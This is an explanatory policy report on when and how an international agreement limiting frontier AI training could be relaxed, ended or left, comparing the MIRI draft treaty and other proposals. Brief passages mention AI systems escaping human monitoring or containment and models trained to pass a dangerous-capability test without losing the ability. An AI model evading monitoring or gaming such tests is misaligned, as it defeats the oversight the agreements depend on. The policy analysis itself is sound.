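# When to relax an international agreement that limits frontier AI development

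## What the agreements would limit and what relaxing them means

Under an international agreement to limit frontier AI development, states would jointly stop, cap or slow the building of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. Researchers have published drafts and outlines since 2023, and most of them expect the limits to come off eventually, because the systems that worry them could also bring large benefits. They have given much less attention to how the limits would come off. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, attributes this to people having to think through the restrictions first. Governments would still want to know before signing, since a state that sees no way out of a treaty has a reason not to join.

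The main fear behind the proposals is that someone will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before solving alignment. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because engineers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets billions of numerical weights, and nobody can reliably tell from those weights how the system will act in a new situation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that developers are not on track to solve the problem in time. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff hold some of the most pessimistic views in the field, but they point out that a government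 might want the same limits for other reasons, such as cyberattacks, engineered pathogens or mass unemployment. This range of reasons makes an agreement easier to sign, but parties who accepted a limit for different reasons may later disagree about when those reasons no longer apply.

### Why the proposals count computation

Training a model means running a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second.) The compute used to train the top models grew about 1.5 billion times over fourteen years, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

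Al Ramiah and colleagues defend compute as a measurable stand-in for risk. Aviation authorities can estimate danger from accident records and known ways for aircraft to fail, but AI regulators have no equivalent. Tests of a finished model catch only the dangers that testers thought to look for, whereas a rule about the size of a training run applies before the model exists. Inspectors can also count the hardware, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain.

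The weakness of a compute threshold is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. Scher and colleagues admit this, and they choose a low threshold because they think one set too high could be disastrous. Their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train some models that were already public in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

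### The forms a limit can take

The MIRI draft proposes a halt that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as the safety problems do, potentially for decades.

A compute cap also sets a ceiling on training compute, but the parties expect to raise it. Finke assumes they do so in a series of steps. The starting level makes a large difference. A ceiling above today's largest runs lets development go on much as before until someone reaches it, while one below them restricts development immediately.

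Under a triggered pause, developers work freely until some specified event and then stop. For Al Ramiah and colleagues, the event is a training run that crosses a compute threshold. It could also be a finding, such as a test that reveals a dangerous ability. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November 2026, comes close to this version. OpenAI, which had paused training of its most capable models that September, proposes that developers should pass each of a series of capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It prefers to measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. At the first threshold, the question would be whether humans can still monitor the model. A limit of this type includes the condition for relaxing it, since developers who demonstrate the safeguards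 may proceed, but somebody still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues for slowing AI development and calls stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable." He proposes, among other things, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. His proposal is an outline for American legislation, but countries could write the same design into an agreement.

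Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If policymakers always want a larger lead, any scare about Chinese progress becomes an argument for dropping the limit, whatever the state of safety research.

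The strictest option is a ban that is never relaxed. Two members of the US Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Relaxing, ending and leaving

Relaxing an agreement means loosening its limits while keeping it in force. For example, the parties to a cap might raise it from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP while inspectors keep counting chips, and they could lower it again if the next models turn out badly. Finke calls whatever must be true before this happens a relaxation condition. Meeting a termination condition ends the agreement altogether, including the inspections and the forum in which the parties could restore the limit. Finke treats a sufficiently high ceiling as equivalent to termination. This is true for developers, but governments could still keep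 the monitoring under such a ceiling. Withdrawal means that one state leaves while the agreement continues for the rest.

The body that an agreement creates decides whether to relax it. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues keep it small so that it can make changes quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the threshold.

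Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, a treaty can end as its own text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.

A government that withdraws acts on its own judgement, usually after a notice period. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely such case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the states inside it.

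That case also shows why the three decisions call for different evidence. Good evidence that alignment works is a reason to relax the limits for everyone. A rival's new data centres may lead a state to withdraw, but they are not evidence about whether the systems it would then build are safe.

Sometimes the parties will fail to decide anything, and the agreement's default rule will then determine whether the limits lapse or continue. A moratorium is a suspension that is at least initially temporary. If it has an expiry date, it lapses unless the parties renew it. A treaty of unlimited duration continues unless they act.

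### Too early and too late

If the parties lift the limits too early, a developer may build a system that nobody can control, and nobody could then correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the prime minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The parties would also face strong pressure to relax the limits. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy the letter of any relaxation condition, whatever its purpose.

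Keeping the limits too long would also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and his forecast may well be too optimistic. But Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, also list forgone benefits among the drawbacks of their own proposal, along with losses to industry and financial markets and some new openings for authoritarian abuse.

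Limits can also stay in place after the danger has passed. If ending the agreement requires everyone's consent, a single party can prevent that, and Finke warns that some actors may devote resources to doing so. A long pause might make ending the agreement more dangerous, if chips accumulate in the meantime and developers can then use them all at once (a hardware overhang).

A catastrophe after an early exit would be obvious to any survivors, whereas nobody can identify the patients whom an undiscovered drug would have saved. A late exit is also easier to correct than an early one, since governments can lift next year a limit that they should have lifted this year. Advocates of a halt rely heavily on this asymmetry. It matters less to someone who thinks the risk is small, or who expects the delay to last decades, because lifting the limits later does not help people who died in the meantime.

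### Why a fixed cap loosens by itself

A compute cap written as a fixed number becomes less strict every year. Researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so the same amount of compute buys a more capable model. Finke notes that, for this reason, even a cap below the amount developers commonly use would not stop progress.

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The table shows how this affects a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP.

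| Years since the cap began | Compute at the start that would have bought what the cap now permits | Compute now needed to match a 10^24 FLOP run at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

After five years, the cap permits models as capable as those that 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP could have trained at the start, because 3^5 = 243. Training a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B would exceed the cap on the first day but fit under it during the second year. The right-hand column shows a harder problem for inspectors. A little over four years in, a developer could match the strongest model the original cap allowed with less than 10^22 FLOP, and the MIRI draft requires no approval or monitoring for runs of that size.

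The five-year factor depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. It is 243 if the compute needed falls to a third each year, 32 if it falls to a half, and 3,125 if it falls to a fifth. A halt might slow the improvement, since researchers could no longer test ideas on the largest runs.

Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research as well as compute. They would prohibit algorithmic research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is much harder to detect than chips, so these restrictions are probably more fragile than the compute limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead let the panel revise the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than earlier models needed. They cite the EU's AI Act as a precedent, since it lets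 the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full vote of Parliament.

Under either approach, someone has to keep acting just to hold the limit where it was. This complicates the default rule, because if the parties deadlock and a cap fixed in FLOP "continues", it still loosens without any of them having decided that it should.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have agreed to talk about AI risk and little else. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again within days (The Korea Times,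 *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Senior Chinese AI figures have rejected calls for a slowdown (The Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit that November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards Prime Minister Andy Burnham has in mind: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. None is a limit on training compute. Few people know what form the compact would take, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico.

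## What published proposals say about ending the limits

Researchers and campaigners wrote the published terms for ending a limit, so the terms aren't binding, but they show what people who want limits would accept as a reason to loosen them.

### The grounds for lifting the MIRI halt

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed text, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They suggest four grounds for lifting the halt:

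- a strong field of alignment research with a record, built up over years, of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored project to carry out the development with due caution

World leaders could add other conditions, such as an answer to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. The proposal leaves the exact details open to debate.

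These grounds appear in the essay that introduces the agreement, but not in the agreement's fifteen articles. MIRI's *Summary*, a later overview, also leaves them out and describes only what the halt would give the world time to do. The United States and China could therefore legally lift the halt without any progress on alignment, or keep it after researchers had met every suggested condition.

The grounds also leave a lot to judgement, because Scher and colleagues do not specify how many years the record should cover or which experts must agree for there to be a consensus. The lack of a definition of consensus is a serious gap, since experts differ widely on how hard alignment is. If the consensus has to include the most pessimistic researchers, among them MIRI's own, it may never come. If a majority is enough, the AI companies that employ many of the experts would have a lot of influence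 over it. It is easier to check whether the monitored project exists, but governments could set one up whenever they liked, so its existence would not be evidence that development is safe.

Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They design for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and because leaders could still end a long pause early if they decided a short one was enough. They also foresee a possible reason for exit that is unrelated to alignment. If leaders suspected that someone was secretly building superintelligence despite the agreement, they might have to weigh that risk against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves.

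### How the MIRI draft would change the cap

Under Article III, an expert staff called the Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to the compute thresholds. The Executive Council of the United States and China decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's actions. If the two countries cannot agree, the thresholds stay as they are.

Article I bans superintelligence regardless of the compute used, so raising the cap would not make it legal. Lifting that ban would require an amendment, which also takes effect by consensus of the Council. Parties outside the Council would receive the proposed text with an explanation and could send recommendations, which the Council would only have to consider. A country such as India or France could therefore join the halt and have no vote on when it ends. If the Council later admitted such countries as members, each would gain a veto,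 making the halt harder to lift.

The limits can be tightened much faster than they can be relaxed. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, may change the thresholds immediately "where inaction poses a security risk." If researchers discovered a training method that made a run of 10^24 FLOP far more capable, the Director-General could cut the cap to 10^23 the same day without asking either government. The change would last thirty days. Keeping it longer would require the Council's approval, as any lasting change does, and either power could veto it and bring back the old cap. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again.

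The wording does not restrict this emergency power to tightening. A Director-General might argue that a higher cap was urgent because a rival outside the agreement was catching up. Thirty days would be long enough to matter, since a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their theoretical speed, performs 10^25 operations in about 23 days, and lowering the cap afterwards would not undo the training.

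Another rule closes most of this gap. Every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country's inspectors may refuse. So even after both governments had agreed to raise the cap, either could still block a particular run. Developers may also use only methods on an approved list. If monitoring turned up worrying abilities or behaviour partway through, the technical body could pause the run until it judged that continuing was safe.

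Article IV of the draft also lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. These exceptions can include runs above the cap, again subject to veto. This is probably the easiest relaxation to agree on, because it keeps most of the benefits that a halt would lose and leaves the general limit in place. It depends on inspectors being able to tell a medical model from a general one.

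### Reviews and the evidence behind them

Article XIII lets the technical body require tests of models that developers trained within the limits, and the results inform any revision of the thresholds. Scher and colleagues mainly want these tests to catch progress that slips past the research ban, which would be a reason to tighten the thresholds. The same tests could in principle support loosening, but they would not cover the models above the cap that loosening would allow.

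Most of the results would stay confidential. The technical body may give governments a summary, and it may release details to them or to the public if the Director-General thinks this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Evidence that a type of system is safer than people feared would not obviously qualify for release. Scientists outside the body might then find it hard to argue for relaxation or to check others' arguments for it.

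The Council would also hold a conference every three years, open to all parties. The conference would assess how the agreement is working but could not change it. Three years is a long interval for a cap that becomes less restrictive as training methods improve, and Scher and colleagues concede that the interval may need to be shorter.

An earlier version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had quite different voting rules. It accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and describes a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Any party to the treaty could block an amendment, which the commentary explains as protection against short-term pressure to relax thresholds. But the council could change the thresholds themselves without an amendment, by a majority of the members present and voting. Ten members made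 a quorum, so as few as six votes could have raised the cap over the objections of both the United States and China.

The November 2025 draft removes that possibility, and its commentary again presents the consensus rule as a defence against pressure to relax. But the rule also lets a single government keep the halt going for any reason. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI. A country that was behind when the halt began would lose less from it, and might veto relaxation long after the safety case for the halt had weakened.

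### Why leaving is no substitute for relaxing

The MIRI agreement has unlimited duration. Under Article XV, a state may withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must either hand over its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or show inspectors that they are permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face what the draft calls Protective Actions, which start with sanctions and can extend to sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

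A government that thinks the limits are no longer needed therefore has to persuade the Council, because it cannot leave and resume development. Scher and colleagues want these terms because they fear that one departure would set off a race. They believe the terms go beyond those of past treaties.

The terms would probably work as intended for a small state, but they look much weaker for the United States or China. If either one left, the other would be the only remaining member of the original Council and would have to make a superpower surrender its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal terms can fail, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They list stronger options that they did not adopt, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips.

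### How much proof the other proposals ask for

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a shorter treaty two years before the MIRI draft, with the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. An international agency could lift the ceiling if it acquired "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

The agency would also do research on powerful AI to learn how to control it. It would therefore be judging its own work, and after years of effort its staff would have reasons to find their evidence compelling. The parties would have no vote on the matter. The agency does not exist yet, and the treaty only obliges states to negotiate in good faith about creating one. Since the treaty enters into force shortly after a second state ratifies it, the ceiling could apply for years before anyone had the power to lift it.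 The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, but Miotti gives them no voting rule.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would allow training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, only if their safety "can be guaranteed" and they remain under strong democratic control. Large training runs would need approval from an international agency. Testing cannot guarantee safety, and PauseAI itself warns against relying fully on tests, so its condition is close to a permanent ban if taken literally. Under a looser reading, the agency would decide what counts as a guarantee, but the proposal has no voting rule for the agency.

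In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme for companies in which development continues until a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The model's developer then stops work on it and on similar models, and other developers stop their similar work too. The developer investigates and adds safeguards, and the companies resume once the model reaches a safety threshold.

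Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for ending a pause might be stricter than the one that triggered it, with harder and more varied tests. A developer who only had to pass the failed test could train the model to do so without removing the underlying ability. They do not specify the level, and they expect that whoever decides will need discretion.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a similar treaty, but with governments in charge. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would audit each model above a compute threshold during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Scholefield and colleagues give no rule for ending the pause, but they want the institutes to be convinced of a model's safety in the first place, so presumably a developer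 could resume after convincing the institutes that the risk had fallen. The institutes could ask for evidence that the risk is below a stated number. The paper's example is the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of reactor core damage.

Their review of other proposals also shows disagreement about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Akash Wasil, in a separate paper, would make developers provide positive evidence of safety. When the evidence is unclear, which may be most of the time, development continues if policymakers carry the burden, and the limits stay in place if developers do.

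### Who would judge the evidence

Safety institutes have the expertise to judge a model, but they may not be independent enough for an international agreement. Scholefield and colleagues say an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, because these tests require deep access and security clearance. They therefore expect the institutes to recognise one another's results. An American institute might then decide whether an American company could resume, and China would have to trust that decision. Scholefield and colleagues do not explain what would happen if two institutes disagreed.

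Alaga and Schuett work through this choice more fully, with four versions of their scheme:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself when to resume. They expect the other companies to want to resume before the one whose model failed.
- **A contract between developers.** The companies decide together. This may break competition law, and a company could still resume and pay the penalty.
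- **A shared auditor.** One outside organisation tests everyone's models and gives permission to resume.
- **Legal requirements.** A regulator decides, on the auditor's recommendation.

They would prefer any of the other options to voluntary pausing, and think the shared auditor comes closest to being both desirable and achievable. Developers might resist giving one organisation so much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars. Using several auditors would ease that worry but make it harder to agree on a common danger threshold. A company that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause, or argue for keeping one in place, so that it could catch up. An auditor would therefore have to discount the views of interested companies when deciding whether to start or end a pause.

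In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for closing the "gates" to superintelligence and to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would let humanity as a whole choose to go further, but only with strong safety guarantees and after a meaningful global dialogue. This is a demanding standard of legitimacy, and no existing institution could make such a decision on humanity's behalf. But it responds to a real weakness in the MIRI draft, which would let two governments decide for everyone.

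### Limits that might never come off

Under some proposals, the limits might never end. PauseAI holds that if alignment turns out to be unsolvable, nobody should ever train the systems covered by its proposed pause. Miotti's treaty has a similar effect because it bans human-level AI and superintelligence outright, separately from its compute ceiling, and the clause that lets the treaty's agency lift the ceiling does not cover this ban. Even if the agency had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely, and lifted the ceiling, it would still have no right to build it. Miotti may not have intended this, since the preamble refers to a future time when the world is confident enough to go ahead. Amending the treaty to fix this would probably require every party's consent.

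Aguirre is more comfortable with permanent limits, partly because the proposed limits are looser. An example implementation caps training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's cap, and running a system at 10^20 operations per second. Aguirre expects AI tools below these limits to advance medicine and science while people remain in control of them. If that is right, a permanent limit would give up far fewer benefits, and there would be less pressure to end it. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the greatest benefits require superintelligence.

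The same example includes a much more practical way to end a pause. The United States would begin with a pause of its own and tell other countries that it might lift the pause if they did not take similar steps. The pause could then end because of how other countries behaved, even if the evidence about safety had not changed.

Other proposals would let development move to a joint or globally monitored project while the limits on companies stay in place. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge's treaty draft would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would allow nobody to go above 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and co-authors also propose a joint laboratory, along with a ban on anything that poses an unacceptable risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. MIRI's suggestion of a globally monitored project is similar. Governments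 might find such a laboratory easier to agree on than a general relaxation, because they would have one site to inspect, but its staff would control very powerful AI. Scholefield and colleagues recommend no exemption for an international institute.

The table sets out the terms for each proposal.

| Proposal | Condition for lifting | Who decides | What happens without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
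| Scher and colleagues | Suggested only: years of solved alignment problems, consensus on methods, misuse controls, a monitored global project | United States and China, by consensus | The halt continues; emergency changes lapse after 30 days |
| Miotti | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely | A future international agency | The ceiling stays; no voting rule for the yearly conference |
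| Scholefield and colleagues | None stated; presumably the institutes no longer see an unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes, with states enforcing | No rule |
| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency | The pause continues, for good if alignment is unsolvable; no deadlock rule |
| Alaga and Schuett | The model reaches a safety threshold, at a level left open | Developers singly or jointly, an auditor, or a regulator | The pause continues, except that under voluntary pausing each developer can resume when it likes |
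| Aguirre | Strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue | Humanity as a whole | The gates stay closed; the United States may lift its own first pause if others refuse to join |

Under most of these proposals, the limits stay in place if no decision is made, as one would expect from authors who worry more about lifting limits too early than about keeping them too long. Governments with large AI industries would probably bargain for something else, such as an expiry date, which neither Miotti nor Scher and colleagues include.

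### Whether the MIRI draft has an exit plan

In online debate about the MIRI draft, critics have objected that it has no good exit plan. They mostly prefer a controlled build-up, in which an international regime would let developers keep building more capable systems slowly, under supervision, and would use those systems to help with safety research. A defender of the halt replied that the draft creates a body with the power to change the rules, which could make judgement calls once people started to produce credible safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use). The defender argued that any more specific plan written now would be guesswork, and that people who know more should settle the details later.

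One critic answered that once the body starts approving development, the halt becomes the controlled build-up that the critics wanted from the start. The disagreement is then about which safety cases are good enough. That critic would accept evidence that people can supervise and contain a system even if its aims are wrong. Those who favour a halt tend to doubt that anyone could contain a system capable enough to solve the hard parts of alignment.

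The critics also think that a halt would slow the research needed to produce the evidence for ending it, which the other side disputes. They doubt that a halt could last for decades, and one of them reported that regimes of this kind often broke down in war games. If that is realistic, the halt may collapse before anyone has a safety case to present. The exceptions in Article IV help a little, since they could cover large training runs for safety evaluations, but both powers would have to agree to each one.

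The defender's reply is convincing about the content of the conditions. Nobody in 2025 could have written a reliable test for aligned superintelligence, and Alaga and Schuett left their safety threshold open for much the same reason. The reply is less convincing about procedure, which can be settled without knowing what the evidence will be. The draft could have given scientists and developers a right to submit a safety case, set a deadline for the Council's answer, or required a government that vetoes relaxation to publish its reasons. As written, it lets either power keep the halt in place without explaining why.

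## Candidate conditions compared

Researchers cannot yet write a reliable test for safe superintelligence, but governments can already choose what kind of condition should end the limits. Finke compares seven kinds in what appears to be the only paper devoted to the subject.

The comparison assumes a cap on training compute that rises in steps. The parties are the NATO members and China, and some states outside the agreement have a small capacity to build frontier AI. No party can switch off another's chips, so a government that breaks the rules mainly risks its reputation. The United States is about seven months ahead of China. Finke also assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they all expect large economic gains from unrestricted development.

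### The criteria and the grades

Finke judges each condition by its accuracy, verifiability, effect on sovereignty and precedent. An accurate condition is met when, and only when, the risk has fallen far enough, even if companies and governments try to manipulate it. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether it has been met. A condition preserves sovereignty if a government that changes its mind about AI still has a way out. Precedent counts in a condition's favour if earlier agreements used something similar successfully. Accuracy and verifiability usually conflict, because progress in safety research is hard to measure, while a date is easy to check but has no connection to the risk.

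Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on how much governments fear AI and how much they expect to benefit from it. Governments that strongly fear AI would give up more sovereignty, as states did when they accepted nuclear inspections. If they also expect large benefits, accuracy matters more, because they lose more when a condition keeps safe AI off the market.

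| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
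| Deferring the conditions | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

### How to game each condition

An agreement with **no condition** for ending it ends only when every party consents. Unanimous consent is some evidence that the risk has fallen, but the limits may outlast the risk, because anyone who wants to keep them has to persuade only one government to hold out. A company that wants the limits lifted would have to persuade every government, so it would probably find it easier to persuade its own to break the agreement.

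With a **fixed time limit**, the agreement expires on a set date unless the parties vote to extend it. Finke points out that developers who expect no extension could spend the last years preparing, for example by buying chips for a large training run the day the limits end. The parties might then have to restrict the preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Both sides would also know when to lobby, and opponents of release might hold back an alarming test result until just before the vote.

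Under a clause on **extraordinary events**, like the one in the MIRI draft, each state decides for itself whether events justify leaving, so this condition gets low grades for accuracy and verifiability. A company could help create such an event by building data centres in a country outside the agreement and then warning its own government about that country's progress. Governments that want to keep the limits can refuse to recognise a state's exit, as many did when North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

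**Absence of incidents** is a possible condition because people would keep using existing AI systems under the cap, and a long period without serious harm might show that controls on misuse work. The parties could hardly require zero incidents, since the AI Risk Repository, a research database, recorded 370 in 2025. They would need to agree on a tolerable number or severity. Developers could hide incidents or blame users, because the cause of the harm is often unclear. Finke warns that someone who wants the limits kept could cause incidents on purpose. A few deliberate incidents would be hard to notice, since the database attributed 211 of the 370 to malicious actors.

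The parties could also create a **global AI project** and relax the limits for it alone. Companies could promote a project that existed mostly on paper while they did the real work as its contractors. If the condition requires a particular state to take part, that state can keep the limits in force by staying out. Finke also doubts that many governments would want to create a body that might become more powerful than they are. Even if they did, the project would need its own rules for when to stop and resume.

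**Progress in preparedness** covers safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and unemployment. This is the only kind of condition graded high for accuracy, but someone has to judge the progress. The parties might ask a council of experts how likely a catastrophe is over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. As printed, Finke's rule would end the agreement if it made a catastrophe substantially less likely, which must be a mistake for the opposite. Governments might still reject the council's answer if they worried about different risks or were willing to accept more risk.

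Alternatively, the parties could give the council a list of research problems to check off, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Candidates include mathematical proofs that a system meets safety requirements and tests in which paid attackers fail to break its safeguards. Developers could train a system to pass a published test, or try to get sympathetic experts appointed. People who want to keep the limits could appoint experts who would never be satisfied, or keep adding problems to the list. Finke recommends no particular test and considers none sufficient alone.

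**Deferring the conditions** means that the parties agree on limits now and set up an organisation to propose the exit terms later. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research and added binding restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, with restrictions applying at once, because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion did. The organisation could watch how the restrictions affected safety research before writing the terms for lifting them. But lobbyists on both sides would then concentrate on the organisation's staff, and any government that expected to benefit from a deadlock could reject every draft.

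### Finke's recommendation

Finke recommends deferring the choice of conditions, with a deadline. The new organisation would have five years to propose conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would then decide whether to accept them. If they could not agree, the agreement would end unless they extended it by two years. Finke wants the parties to decide because the organisation might otherwise set the conditions too strictly or too loosely.

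Any state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. To set that period, Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that has been far behind but has just obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The parties need to be free to respond before it finishes. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre is twelve months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chooses four. This is short compared with other treaties. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

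This calculation assumes a cap close to the size of today's largest runs and doesn't work for a much lower one. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their theoretical speed, could reach the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. A state could install that many chips much faster than it could build a gigawatt data centre, so even four months' notice might be too long. A longer period would be safe if the parties could see or stop a rival's chip purchases. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

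### What the grades can support

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and Finke gives no scoring rules that someone else could apply. Some grades do not match the paper's text. Absence of incidents gets a medium grade for accuracy, although Finke calls it weak evidence and thinks it "far from clear" that a period without incidents under the limits would predict safety without them. An agreement with no exit condition has medium precedent in the table but low precedent in the text.

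If low, medium and high ratings are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points and absence of incidents comes second with 21. Lowering the incident condition's accuracy rating to "low" cuts its score to 17, which ties it for last place among the six graded kinds of condition. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first, so progress in preparedness leads only because accuracy has the most weight.

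The recommendation is harder to defend by these criteria. Deferral has no grade for accuracy because its accuracy depends on what the organisation proposes. It is a sensible way to reach a good preparedness condition that nobody can write yet. But if the organisation fails, the agreement ends on a fixed date, and states may leave earlier by citing extraordinary events. Both mechanisms have low grades for accuracy, the criterion Finke ranks first. The limits would end after a disagreement whether or not the risk had fallen.

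Finke assumes that all the parties take the risk about equally seriously, which makes disagreement look unlikely. If they do, they will probably agree on conditions or on an extension, and the default rule hardly matters. It matters most when their beliefs have diverged, and it would then end the limits against the wishes of the more worried governments. If an extension requires unanimity, any one of more than thirty governments could end the agreement. Finke mentions a variant in which the consent of a chosen group of states would be enough.

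### Who gets their way in a deadlock

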